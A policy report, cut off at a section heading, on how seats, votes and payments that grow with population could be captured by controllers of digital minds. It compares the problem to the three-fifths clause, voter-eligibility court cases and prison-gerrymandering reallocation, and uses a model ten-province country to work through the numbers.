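# Designing population-based claims so that digital minds do not enrich their controllers

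## How controllers could gain from claims that grow with population

A population-based claim is an entitlement to seats, votes, money or other resources that grows with the number of people or minds counted. The most familiar case is apportionment, the division of legislative seats among places or groups according to their counted population, which usually gives a province with more people more seats in the national legislature. Similarly, a city with more residents gets a bigger grant, and under a universal basic income (a regular payment to every person, whatever their means) a family of five receives five times as much as someone living alone.

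Claims that grow with population work tolerably well for humans, mostly because human populations grow slowly and nobody owns the people in them. Neither condition necessarily holds for a digital mind, meaning a software system that has, or that others assume to have, interests that matter morally for the system's own sake. A digital mind would run on somebody's hardware, and its controller, whether a developer, an owner or a state, would decide whether it runs, what it is like and what it may do. So if the law assigns something to every digital mind, the controller may end up with it. Capture occurs when a controller gains the power or money that a claim assigns on account of the minds it controls.

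For now this is mostly hypothetical. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) allows that current AI systems might matter morally, but only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. *Artificial Persons* (2026) adopts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and argues that a system without feelings could have both. It holds that no current system does, but that designers may soon be able to build one, which could then make valid claims in its own right.

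The rest of this report assumes that some digital minds have moral status. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) defines this as mattering, or having interests that matter, at least to some degree for their own sake. The assumption gives a legislature a moral reason not to leave digital minds out of every count, which it could otherwise do without wronging anyone. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma who has the cognitive makeup of an ordinary adult and lives under the same laws and markets as everyone else. Emma cannot vote, own property or sign a contract, and her maker does not let her voice political views in case they annoy customers.

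Giving such minds rights also carries risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and even sue, but warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by handing over power legitimately. Digital minds might also get the vote well before anyone is sure which of them deserve it. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that treating AI systems as full persons whenever they might be persons would open a path to citizenship and the vote for systems that are, in his example, only 15 percent likely to be persons. Experts in the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median forecast that 30 percent of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm, though their answers varied a lot.

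### Seats for people who could not vote

The US Constitution gave slaveholding states extra political power for the people they enslaved. Article I divided House seats and direct taxes among the states by adding to each state's free population "three fifths of all other Persons", which meant slaves. Enslaved people could not vote, so the free voters of those states, including slaveholders, chose who filled the extra seats. The advantage carried over to the Electoral College, which picks the President, as the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) explains in *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021). John Quincy Adams, a later President, complained in his diary in 1820 that the masters enjoyed "nearly a double share of representation". Many historians have argued that Thomas Jefferson owed his 73–65 victory in 1800 to the clause. In *The Three-Fifths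 Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*, Rosin (2018) does not dispute the advantage but finds this claim poorly argued, because a Constitutional Convention that left slaves out would probably have chosen a different size for the House, and Jefferson could still have won with some of those sizes.

### Copying and the count

An invented country shows how the same mechanism would work with digital minds. It has ten provinces, A to J, each with 1 million people, 750,000 of them voters. The provinces share 100 seats in proportion to counted population, so each has 10. A developer in province A runs 10 million digital minds. If the census counts them, A has 11 million of the country's 20 million inhabitants and gets 55 seats, while every other province drops to 5. The minds do not vote, so A's 750,000 human voters fill its 55 seats. That is about 13,600 voters per seat, against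 150,000 elsewhere, which makes a vote in A worth eleven times a vote in B. A would need fewer than 10 million minds for a majority, since 8 million would already give it exactly half of the seats.

Counting each mind as a fraction of a person would not solve this problem, because the developer can run more minds to make up the difference. At three-fifths, the developer's 10 million minds add 6 million to A's count, and A gets 43.75 seats (a real apportionment would round). The developer can return A to 55 seats by running 16.7 million minds.

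| Weight of each mind | Minds in A | Seats for A | Seats for each other province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 million | 10 | 10 |
| Full | 10 million | 55 | 5 |
| Three-fifths | 10 million | 43.75 | 6.25 |
| Three-fifths | 16.7 million | 55 | 5 |
| One-tenth | 10 million | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| One-tenth | 100 million | 55 | 5 |

A fractional weight therefore only raises the number of minds A needs to regain its 55 seats. For any weight above zero, that number is 10 million divided by the weight. The limited American figures look similar. The three-fifths clause gave the South about fourteen extra seats in the apportionment that took effect in 1793, and CSAC estimates that a full count would have added six more, three of them for Virginia. A Virginian planter, however, had no quick way to make up the missing two-fifths with more people.

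*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) begins with how quickly digital minds could multiply. Software can be copied exactly and quickly if there is hardware to run it, and firms can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. An operator who deletes a mind can immediately replace it with a fully grown copy of the newest edition, while human parents wait nine months for a baby. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. Competition from these new workers might also drive wages toward the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human can live on. More people would then need public transfers just as the number of claimants rose sharply.

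Basic income becomes unworkable first. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do, their growth soon exhausts the budget, and an equal stipend must fall below what a human needs to survive. Allocating the money by benefit is no better for humans, because the amount that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Suppose the ten-province country divides a fixed fund of $120 billion a year equally among its 10 million people, giving each $12,000. If the developer's 10 million digital minds in province A also qualify, the payment falls to $6,000 and half the fund goes to them.

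David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2022), thinks the dilemma arises partly from assuming that equal treatment requires equal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call that unfair, so a state could pay humans more because humans need more. This seems right as an answer to the charge of discrimination, but it does less to limit spending, since even with a small payment per mind, the total grows with the number of minds. Controllers could also still gain. If the minds work for their developer, a stipend that covers their running costs would use public money for expenses, such as electricity, that the developer would otherwise pay.

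Equal voting rights cause a similar problem. The country has 7.5 million human voters, so 10 million digital minds with one vote each would make up 57 percent of the electorate. Shulman and Bostrom write that democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital supermajority to political control, including control of transfer payments and the system of property rights. If several kinds of mind competed for power, the kind with the most copies would tend to gain control.

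The argument relies on transfer payments without discrimination, political equality and reproductive liberty, which most people in democracies already accept. To avoid its conclusion, a society would have to favor humans over digital minds of equal moral status and greater need, limit how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any such rule by asking whether people would accept it for humans who had the same powers, for instance if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They think people would, and mention rules that might pass this test, such as requiring bonds and permits for new minds or making a creator share its vote with its copies.

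Three years later, Bostrom and Shulman put the voting problem more sharply. Once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they write, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". Unlike the supermajority, which votes for its own interests, these minds would vote as their controller wanted, so the controller would benefit.

Even if a country modified one person, one vote by giving digital minds no vote, their controllers would still profit if the census counted them, as it counted enslaved people who could not vote in the slave states. *Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 draft by Schwitzgebel, describes both voting and census schemes. A wealthy character called Robo-Elon makes a million AI duplicates just in time to register them for the November elections, and in a variant he makes them the day before the census. A seven-year waiting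 period, which Schwitzgebel compares to the usual wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, might delay the voting scheme for a few election cycles, but the census scheme would work even if the duplicates could never vote.

### When one more mind pays

Whether a controller has a reason to do any of this comes down to one comparison, the capture condition. One more mind is profitable when

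share captured × entitlement added > creation cost + expected penalty

The entitlement added is how much one more mind increases the claim, measured in dollars or, for political weight, in what the controller would pay for it. The share captured is the fraction of that increase that reaches the controller, from none to all. Creation cost covers hardware and power, minus anything the mind earns by working. The expected penalty is the size of the sanction times the chance that the authorities impose it.

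Suppose each digital mind receives a stipend of $6,000 a year and costs its controller $1,000 a year to run. A controller that keeps half of the stipend takes $3,000 and makes a profit of $2,000 per mind. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $20,000 per mind to make the scheme unprofitable. Alternatively, a rule that kept the controller's share below one-sixth would eliminate the profit without fines.

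Competition among controllers makes the loss to humans larger. If many controllers each keep the whole stipend and the fund stays at $120 billion, they will add minds until the stipend falls to $1,000, the yearly cost of running one. This happens when the country contains 110 million digital minds. The 120 million recipients then draw $1,000 each, and every human has lost eleven-twelfths of the original payment. The controllers spend $110 billion a year running minds that exist to collect the stipend, and they make no profit. A single developer without rivals would stop at about 25 million minds, because each new mind also reduces the payments to those it already runs.

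Seats are harder to value than money. Each added million minds brings fewer seats as the population grows, from about 8 for the first million in province A to about 2 for the eleventh, but the seat that completes a majority is probably worth more than all the seats after it. It is also less clear how much of the gain the controller captures. A private developer holds none of A's 55 seats, so it gains only to the extent that A's legislators feel obliged to it, which they may well do if it pays taxes there and funds their campaigns. If the controller is A's government, it captures nearly all of the gain. Southern slaveholders were closer to this second case because they voted and held office in the states that received the seats.

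If a digital mind's work already covers its costs, the controller pays nothing net to create it, and any captured entitlement is a bonus. Slavery had this structure, and some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 recognized the incentive it created. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, whose speeches appear in Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention*, refused on 11 July to encourage the slave trade by granting states representation for enslaved people. On 8 August he said the Southern states would have "an assurance of having their votes in the national government increased in proportion" as they imported more people. Luther Martin of Maryland made the same argument on 21 August, according to the notes in *Slavery and Constitution (August 21, 22)*, and John Rutledge of South Carolina replied that he could not see how the clause would encourage imports.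 Neither side offered figures. Morris and Martin were right about the direction of the incentive, but the clause's separate effect on the trade is hard to isolate because planters had reasons enough to import labor under any apportionment rule.

The incentive could be much stronger with digital minds, depending mostly on how much they cost to create. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware that supports a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. Mathers objects that they give little argument for this beyond the expectation that hardware will keep getting cheaper. The objection is fair, and much of the problem would go away if running a humanlike mind stayed as expensive as feeding and housing a person. But controllers could profit once the cost fell below the share of the entitlement they capture. A fractional weight is therefore a poor long-term defense,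 because it reduces the captured amount only once, while cheaper hardware keeps lowering the cost.

### Five choices in the design of a claim

Anyone designing a population-based claim has to decide who counts, how much each one adds to the claim, where the count is credited, who exercises the claim, and what it costs to create a new claimant. Each decision changes a term in the capture condition. Delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention argued over most of these questions, usually with a stake in the outcome.

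A digital mind adds to a population-based claim only if it is in the counting base, the set of people or minds that a count includes, and controllers will argue for whichever base benefits them. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts pointed out that when three-fifths had been a rule for sharing taxes, delegates from the slave states had stressed how inferior slaves were to free workers, but once legislative seats were at stake, the same states called them equals. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina answered that the eastern states had made the opposite switch. A developer has the same temptation. It might deny that its systems are minds while minds are expensive to own, then assert that they have interests in a census year, when counting them would increase its claims.

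The weight in the table above is how much each one adds. Delegates in Philadelphia considered three weights for slaves. Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed counting only free inhabitants. Pierce Butler and General Pinckney of South Carolina wanted slaves to count in full, but lost by seven states to three. The convention settled on three-fifths. According to Teaching American History, the fraction came from a 1783 formula for sharing costs among the states, where it stood for the wealth that a slave's labor brought to a state. James Madison, defending it in *Federalist 54* (1788), called it a "compromising expedient" that treated slaves as debased by servitude below the level of free inhabitants. Both accounts explain the fraction by a slave's worth or standing, but leave out who gets the seats, which matters more for capture than the fraction does.

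Two of the choices affect the share captured. The first is where the claim is credited. The clause credited slaves to the state that held them. If it had credited them to an account outside their owners' reach, the owners would have gained nothing, and the slaves would still have counted as persons. The second is who exercises the claim. Morris raised this when he asked whether slaves were men and said, "Then make them citizens and let them vote." Letting enslaved people vote would have moved the power held in their name from their masters to them. Giving digital minds the vote is a weaker remedy, because their controller may have shaped what they want.

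A controller gains less from adding a claimant when the price of creating one is higher. Rufus King of Massachusetts told the Convention that he could never agree to let slaves be imported without limit and then represented in the legislature, yet the Constitution kept Congress from banning the trade for twenty years. In *Genuine Information V* (1788), Martin reported the argument that counting slaves when apportioning taxes tended to discourage slavery, while counting them when apportioning seats gave the states an interest in the slave trade. The Constitution did both, so the two effects might have offset each other, but Morris had already told the delegates not to rely on this. He predicted that the federal government would raise its money from trade duties and excises and would hardly ever tax people directly, so the Southern states would keep the seats without paying the tax. A charge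 on new digital minds would have the same weakness if the controller could avoid it, and a state that runs its own minds may also set the charge.

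## Counting only those who are eligible to vote

The simplest way to stop controllers from gaining seats through digital minds is to leave those minds out of the count. Legislatures already leave out some residents, or debate doing so, and the debate usually concerns two ideals of fair representation. Representational equality means that every representative serves the same number of people, whether or not they can vote. Voter equality means that every representative answers to the same number of eligible voters, so that every vote has equal weight.

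When voters make up the same share of the population everywhere, one map satisfies both ideals. Before the developer builds any minds, each seat in the ten-province country stands for 100,000 people and 75,000 voters. Once the census counts the developer's 10 million minds and province A gets 55 seats, every seat stands for 200,000 inhabitants. Representational equality still holds exactly, but a vote in A is now worth eleven times a vote in B. A legislature that checked only inhabitants per seat would not notice this difference. A count of eligible voters would keep A at 10 seats, because the minds in this example cannot vote.

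### What American courts allow

American courts have mostly let states choose between the two ideals. The Supreme Court's *Burns v. Richardson* (1966) concerned Hawaii, which divided seats in its legislature by the number of registered voters. The island of Oahu had 79 percent of the state's population but only 73 percent of its registered voters, probably because few of the service members stationed there registered. Oahu would get 40 of the 51 seats in the state house by population and 37 by registration. The gap was wider within the island, where two districts had 28 percent of the people but 17 percent of the registered voters. Counting registered voters cut those districts' entitlement from eleven representatives to six.

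The Court let the plan stand for the time being. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees equal treatment under state law, did not require states to use census totals or to count aliens, temporary residents or people who had lost the vote through a criminal conviction. He noted in a footnote that the military made up about half the population of the Territory of Hawaii at one point during the Second World War, so a full count could have given permanent residents near the bases far more voting power than other residents. Province A is in a similar position. An outside institution brings in a large population, can withdraw it at will, and keeps it in one place, which increases the voting power of the neighbors.

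Brennan was warier of the registration figures. People in power can influence who registers, and the numbers may jump because of a popular candidate or even the weather. He accepted Hawaii's figures only because they gave roughly the same result as a count of the state's citizens would have.

Fifty years later, in *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), two Texas voters, Sue Evenwel and Edward Pfenninger, argued before the Supreme Court that states must equalize the number of eligible voters in each district. The largest and smallest Texas senate districts differed by about 8 percent in total population but by more than 40 percent in eligible voters. All eight justices rejected the claim. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six of them, held that Texas could use total population because representatives serve all residents, including children with a stake in the schools and people who need help with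 public benefits. The Court declined to decide whether a state could choose to equalize eligible voters instead. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed only with the result, thought that it could.

So a state that wanted to leave nonvoting digital minds out of its own legislative districts could cite *Burns*, and *Evenwel* would not prevent this. For the US House, however, the Fourteenth Amendment requires the count to include "the whole number of persons in each State", so a court would first have to decide whether a digital mind is a person.

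After the Civil War, Congress came close to apportioning House seats by voters, for a reason that also applies well to digital minds. Emancipation meant that freed people would count in full even in states that would not let them vote. Thaddeus Stevens, a leader of the Radical Republicans, calculated that this would give the South 13 more votes in the House, and in December 1865 he proposed apportioning seats by the number of legal voters instead. James G. Blaine objected that women, children and other nonvoters "may have as vital an interest in the legislation of the country" as voters. He also thought the change would hurt loyal states at random, with California getting eight seats and Vermont three although their populations were similar. Congress kept total population and added a cut in seats for states that denied men the vote. Justice Samuel Alito, who also agreed only with the result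 in *Evenwel*, reads this history as mainly a fight over power between states, with principle playing a lesser part. That seems a fair reading of Blaine's arithmetic, but it does not refute his point about nonvoters.

### The dispute over noncitizens

The federal government is now also trying to narrow the population base for apportioning House seats. In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed new criteria for "usual residence", the test that decides whether and where the census counts someone, and said that the concept includes an element of allegiance. According to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026), the rule would remove undocumented immigrants and other noncitizens without green cards from the 2030 apportionment count, on the ground that they are not "true inhabitants" and lack a sufficient tie to the country. The Philadelphia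 Inquirer (2026) reports that it would also remove refugees and asylum seekers. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, replies that every census since 1790 has counted people where they live, regardless of citizenship.

The rule was not final in mid-November. It had received 149,928 public comments by the 2 November deadline, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expects the Bureau to adopt it more or less as it stands, and thinks the next administration is more likely to reverse it than Congress is to block it. Separately, a bill from Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee would write the exclusion of undocumented immigrants into law. Rivas (2026), in *Missouri drops GOP-led bid to rig elections*, reported in September that Missouri had abruptly dropped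 its lawsuit to have some noncitizens left out.

Leaving out undocumented immigrants would move fairly few House seats. Roll Call cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that it would have moved three, and a 2025 study that found a roughly neutral effect on control of the House since 1980. Neither estimate covered immigrants who are in the country legally but temporarily, so the 2026 proposal could move more seats. By comparison, the developer in province A moves 45 of 100 seats.

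Noncitizens are also a poor model for digital minds, because nobody manufactures immigrants or decides what they will want. Their presence makes the votes of citizens around them count for more, as Missouri complained, but no one controls them the way a developer could control digital minds. The Bureau's allegiance test would work especially badly if a legislature applied it to digital minds. A developer could build minds with a sincere attachment to the country, perhaps at no extra cost, and these minds would pass the test more reliably than most humans.

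### Three counting bases in the ten-province country

Instead of counting every inhabitant, the ten-province country could count only humans, everyone who has a vote, or only those whose vote is independent, meaning that no controller decides how they cast it. The table shows the seats under each base, using the same 10 million digital minds in A and 750,000 human voters in every province. It treats all human votes as independent.

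| Counting base | Digital minds counted in A | Seats for A | Seats for each other province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | None | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone with a vote | 6 million | 50 | 5.6 |
| Everyone with a vote | 10 million | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| Independent votes only | None | 10 | 10 |
| Independent votes only | 1 million | 20.6 | 8.8 |

If the census counts only humans, A returns to 10 seats no matter how many minds the developer runs. In the capture condition, an additional mind then adds no entitlement, so the scheme can't be profitable however cheap the hardware is. Counting all humans or only human voters gives the same result here, since each province's share of all humans equals its share of human voters.

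Counting eligible voters gives the same result only while digital minds cannot vote. If the developer's minds can vote, A gets 61 seats, compared with 55 under the full count. A voter count excludes a quarter of the humans, mostly children, but none of the minds, because a developer has no need to run minds that are too young to vote. A also needs only 6 million minds to reach half the seats, compared with 8 million under the full count.

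The developer gains even more, because it no longer depends on the gratitude of A's human voters. Its minds cast 93 percent of the votes in A, so if they vote as it wishes, it decides who fills the seats.

The difficulty of getting those votes depends on who sets the franchise. If each province does, A's legislature can gain 51 seats by passing one law. The challengers in *Evenwel* pointed to a similar worry among the Framers, that apportioning seats by voters might tempt states to widen the franchise unwisely. If A passed such a law, other provinces would have reason to copy it. If B also ran 10 million minds and gave them the vote, A and B would have 39 seats each, and the remaining eight provinces, with 80 percent of the country's humans, would share 22. National control of the franchise would prevent this race, but a developer with enough money could still lobby the national legislature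 or bring test cases on behalf of its minds.

Counting only independent votes prevents the developer from gaining seats through minds it controls, provided someone can tell which votes are independent. That is a hard problem. If none of the developer's minds qualifies, A stays at 10 seats. If 1 million do, A gets about 21, and every seat in the country represents 85,000 counted voters. The other provinces then lose seats, but to new voters who can vote against the developer. Whether that loss is a harm depends on whether those minds belong in the electorate at all.

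However, the rule sets how many seats A gets without settling who may vote for them. If controlled minds can vote without being counted, the developer still picks all ten of A's representatives, and the rule protects only the other nine provinces.

The three bases also differ in how easily a census can apply them. Alito preferred total population in *Evenwel* partly because its figures are more reliable and harder to manipulate than figures on eligible voters. That holds for humans, but with digital minds total population becomes less reliable and easier to manipulate, because a controller can change the number of inhabitants overnight. A controller would find a count of humans hardest to inflate.

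### Laws against AI personhood

American law does not treat any AI system as a legal person, and several states have passed statutes to prevent it. In 2022, Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota wrote a similar exclusion into its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's House Bill 249, from 2024, forbids any government body in the state to grant or recognize legal personhood in an AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed to deny AI systems personhood and declare them nonsentient. Federal courts have ruled only on narrower questions. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an appeals court held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be human, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another held the same of authors under the Copyright Act.

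These laws protect less against capture than they seem to. They are ordinary statutes, so a legislature that stood to gain seats by counting or enfranchising digital minds could repeal them by a simple majority. A state statute cannot settle who is a "person" for the federal census. Legal personhood also does not determine who gets counted. Corporations are legal persons but no census includes them, and enslaved people counted toward seats in states whose law treated them as property.

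### Whether leaving minds out wrongs them

If only humans were counted, a digital mind with moral status could object that no legislator was answerable to it and that it was excluded because of what it is made of.

On answerability, Ginsburg's reasons for counting nonvoters apply to digital minds about as well as to children. If only humans were counted, each of A's ten representatives would serve 1.1 million inhabitants, compared with 100,000 elsewhere. If the minds need help from public offices, they will get much less of it. But a full count would not make anyone answerable to them either, because only humans would elect A's 55 representatives. Counting children works tolerably because their parents vote and mostly want what is good for them. The human closest to a digital mind is often its controller, who may profit from overworking it. Alito makes a parallel point about slaveholders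 by citing the legal scholar Akhil Amar, who argues that masters could not count as virtual representatives of the people they enslaved, since they did not usually even claim to represent those people's best interests.

A mind that cannot vote therefore loses rather little if it isn't counted when seats are apportioned, but being left out of payments can matter much more. If the $120 billion fund pays only humans, each human again gets the original $12,000, and a digital mind that needs the money to keep running gets nothing. Counting only eligible voters is defensible for apportionment but may be cruel for a stipend, so a country could reasonably use a different basis for each.

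The complaint about material rests on two principles that Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both concern beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under substrate non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same moral status even if they came into existence differently, such as when one grew up from a baby and the other began as a copied file.

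Bostrom and Shulman allow possible exceptions to the substrate principle. On the philosopher Mary Ann Warren's view, for example, pets and human babies have a higher status than their capacities alone would give them, because of their relationships with others. But relationships do not clearly favor humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a rule favoring members of our communities over strangers would not exclude AIs that work as assistants or administrators. People may be closer to these AIs than to humans on the other side of the globe. They also warn that past societies used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppression.

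Bostrom and Shulman's main reply is that the principles concern moral status, and equal status does not always require equal treatment. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient rather than an older one because the younger has more to gain, without thinking the older one matters less. They apply the same reasoning to politics. If someone illegally mass-produces copies, the law might give those copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to reduce the incentive to make them and limit the consequences.

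That is a distinction by origin, and it is compatible with the ontogeny principle only because it doesn't depend on the copies having lower moral status. But this reply could excuse too much, since any legislature that wants to keep a group from power can grant it equal moral status and cite practical reasons. Brennan's opinion in *Burns* suggests a limit: a state may not discount people merely because they are in the military, but may leave out those who fail its residence requirements, military or not. Leaving out minds that a controller directs is like applying the residence requirement, since a mind could come to meet the standard, whereas leaving out every mind made of silicon is more like leaving out every soldier.

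Shulman and Bostrom's test of picturing humans with the same powers applies to copying as well as to births. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most voting clones. This seems right, since few people in the ten-province country would let a billionaire in A copy herself 10 million times in the week before the census and gain 45 seats for the province. People there would accept a rule that ignored the copies, and most would probably accept it even if they had the copying machine themselves.

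They might feel differently about one of those copies twenty years later, if she lived in province B with a job, children and a low opinion of the billionaire. A rule that still excluded her would punish her for how she began, even though the original reason for the rule, that someone made her to swing a count, would no longer describe her. So the test supports rules against mass copying and against control, but gives much weaker support to a permanent ban on counting any digital mind. The test is also somewhat biased, because the people consulted are existing humans who picture themselves as originals. Someone who did not know whether she would be the billionaire or the copy would probably insist on a way for copies to qualify.

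Counting only humans also makes it hard to classify people who become emulations, which are detailed simulations of their brains on a computer. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person could survive in this form. If a citizen of province A became an emulation, a biological definition of "human" would remove her from the census. A definition that treated her as the same person would keep her, but it would need a rule for any further emulations of the same brain.

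Counting only independent votes handles both the emulated citizen and the copy in province B better, because the rule depends on who controls a voter, whatever the voter is made of. However, someone has to judge independence, and the developer will spend money to influence that judgment. If inspectors cannot yet judge independence reliably, a country could start by counting only humans and review the rule at fixed intervals, though the humans who benefit from the rule would vote on whether to end it.

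## Crediting the count to a home instead of the place of control

Leaving digital minds out of the census keeps a controller from gaining seats, but then the minds add to no one's representation. A legislature could instead count every mind and credit it to a place other than where its controller holds it. This is reallocation, which more than a dozen American states already apply to prisoners.

The Census Bureau counts people at their usual residence, which for prisoners is the prison. Prisoners in 48 states cannot vote, so a district with a prison has fewer voters than other districts of the same population, and each voter has more influence. Opponents call this prison gerrymandering. *Prison Gerrymandering in the Context of One Person, One Vote* (Emery and Royer) describes Concord, New Hampshire, where the city council put two state prisons with 1,379 inmates into Ward 5. More than 30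 percent of the ward's population is in prison, which makes a vote there worth 45 percent more than a vote in the other wards. In one city council district in Lumberton, North Carolina, 47 percent of the population is in prison (Kajstura 2026).

The military bases in *Burns* had a similar effect on their neighbors' votes, but most prisoners have a home elsewhere that they will return to. *Prison Gerrymandering Distorts Representation* (Herzig 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study, reports that almost two-thirds of people in state prisons are at least 100 miles from home, and that prisoners serve less than three years on average. The legislators who gain from the count also have a reason to keep the prisons full. Two New York state senators whose districts held more than 17 percent of the state's prisoners led the resistance to softening its harsh drug sentencing laws. This is only suggestive,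 since they may have favored long sentences anyway.

### How a state moves prisoners on paper

Reallocation changes the population figures that mapmakers use without moving any prisoners. The state asks its corrections department for the last home address of everyone in its prisons on census day. Staff clean the list and match each address to a census block, the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes a population. For each match, they subtract one person from the prison's block and add one to the home block. The legislature or redistricting commission then uses the adjusted figures to draw districts.

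Matching the addresses takes most of the work. New York ran every address through Google's mapping service, converted the resulting coordinates back into addresses, and compared those with the originals. Staff then manually checked the addresses that still did not match, using street-level photographs to confirm house numbers and correct misspelled streets.

Redistricting Data Hub's *Statewide Prison Gerrymandering Reforms in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle* (2023) reports how crediting prisoners to their homes changed the population count in Allegany County, Maryland. The adjustment removed 2,359 people from the blocks with prisons and added 105 elsewhere in the county, for a net loss of 2,254. One state legislative district there had 47,008 people in the raw census, about 1,000 over the legal limit. After the adjustment it had 44,733, which is within the limit.

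The subtraction gives a wrong population when the two lists disagree. If the corrections department lists more people at a prison than the Census Bureau counted there, the block ends up with a negative population. *Census Peculiarities in Incarcerated Populations* mentions a professor who pointed out 21 such blocks to Virginia's redistricting committee.

### People whom the state cannot place

Some prisoners have no usable address, because they were homeless, gave only a post office box, or came from another state. States treat them in three ways. Colorado and Virginia count them at the prison. New York and New Jersey count them at large, as part of the state's population but not of any particular district. Maine leaves them out of every district's total. Some states mix these treatments. Delaware and Maryland excluded prisoners from other states but used the prison's address for others who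 had no usable one.

When a state draws its map, counting such prisoners at large has nearly the same effect as dropping them, because no district gains either way. Kajstura's chart of state laws lists California as counting them at large, while the Redistricting Data Hub lists it as removing them. The difference matters more when something depends on the total count. For example, dropping 1,821 people from Maryland's count lowered the target size of a state house district by 13.

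Leaving people at the prison is a much worse rule if the custodian also keeps the records, because every address it fails to record adds to the prison's count. The same problem could arise with digital minds. Suppose the ten-province country credits each of the developer's 10 million minds to the home of the person it works for, and these people are spread evenly across the provinces, but the developer's records lack an address for 4 million of the minds. If the census leaves those minds at the servers in A, A gets 28 seats and every other province gets 8, so the developer could gain seats for A just by keeping bad records. If the census counts them at large or drops them, every province keeps 10.

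### What happened after the 2020 census

Thirteen states adjusted their figures after the 2020 census. Wessler and Kajstura (2024), in *States were incredibly successful at reallocating incarcerated people to their home addresses*, reviewed the results for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group that campaigns for this reform. The table shows six of the states.

| State | State prisoners counted at home | Why the others were not |
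|---|---|---|
| California | 99.7% | Last address outside the state or unknown |
| New York | 91.9% | Addresses that staff could not map |
| Colorado | 82.1% | Out-of-state, incomplete or missing addresses |
| Nevada | 64.1% | Some out-of-state addresses, the rest unexplained |
| Montana | 45.3% | Mostly prison records with no address |
| Rhode Island | 41.0% | Mostly the state's own limit on who could be moved |

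Montana and Rhode Island did badly for different reasons. Of Montana's 2,840 state prisoners, 1,389 had no address on file. Rhode Island mapped addresses for 1,927 of 2,618 people, but chose to count at home only those who were awaiting sentence or had less than two years left to serve. That left 1,354 people, and the state counted 1,074 of them at home.

Wessler and Kajstura prefer a second measure, which leaves out people a state could not or would not move. On that measure Montana scores 96.3 percent and Rhode Island 83.1 percent. It fairly measures how well the mapping staff worked, but the lower figures matter more for capture, because a prisoner whom the state decides not to move still adds to the prison district's population. The Redistricting Data Hub uses a wider base that includes people in federal prisons and local jails, and finds that Montana counted 23 percent of its incarcerated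 adults at home and California 61 percent.

Nine of the 13 states had rules for counting federal prisoners at home. All nine asked the prisoners' custodian, the federal Bureau of Prisons, for addresses several times, but the Prison Policy Initiative reports that none received any. The Bureau told New Jersey that it could not release the data because the request had no law enforcement purpose. A developer asked to say where its digital minds came from could likewise refuse, citing trade secrets or its customers' privacy.

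### How much the maps change

Herzig's February 2026 study estimates the effects of reallocation in 11 states that do not yet practice it for their lower houses, including Georgia, Ohio and Texas. Most prisoners' real addresses are not public, so Herzig used a dataset that estimates them. The dataset assigns each state prisoner to the county that sentenced them, then distributes the prisoners of each race across the county's blocks in proportion to where people of that race live.

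For each state, Herzig had a computer draw 5,000 possible maps from the ordinary census figures and another 5,000 from the adjusted ones. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the population figures from the choices of whoever drew the current districts. Across the eight states with enough Black residents in compact areas to form a Black-majority district, the adjusted maps had on average about 14 more such districts in total. Georgia accounted for almost six of them, and only Texas had no increase. The average number of districts with a Democratic majority rose by only 0.2 across the 11 states.

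Herzig also checked the maps now in force. Courts generally let state legislative districts differ from the ideal size by up to 5 percent in either direction. If prisoners were credited to their homes, 104 of the 1,194 districts would fall outside that range, including 23 in Texas, 17 in Ohio and 19 of West Virginia's 100. Georgia and Illinois would have none, because their districts are already almost equal in size.

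The 14 districts are an estimate of what mapmakers could draw, and a legislature might draw something quite different. The estimate also rests on guessed addresses, though errors within a county probably matter less than counting prisoners outside the rural counties where many prisons stand. Herzig calls the estimates conservative because the data leave out jails and federal prisons.

Herzig also argues that taking prisoners out of the prison district's count is not enough, because their home communities would still be missing them. Removing them ends the advantage of the prison's neighbors, and adding them to the count at home gives representation to the people they left behind and will probably rejoin. A census can easily remove digital minds from the count of the place where they are controlled, but it is much less clear where it should add them.

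### What ties a person to a place

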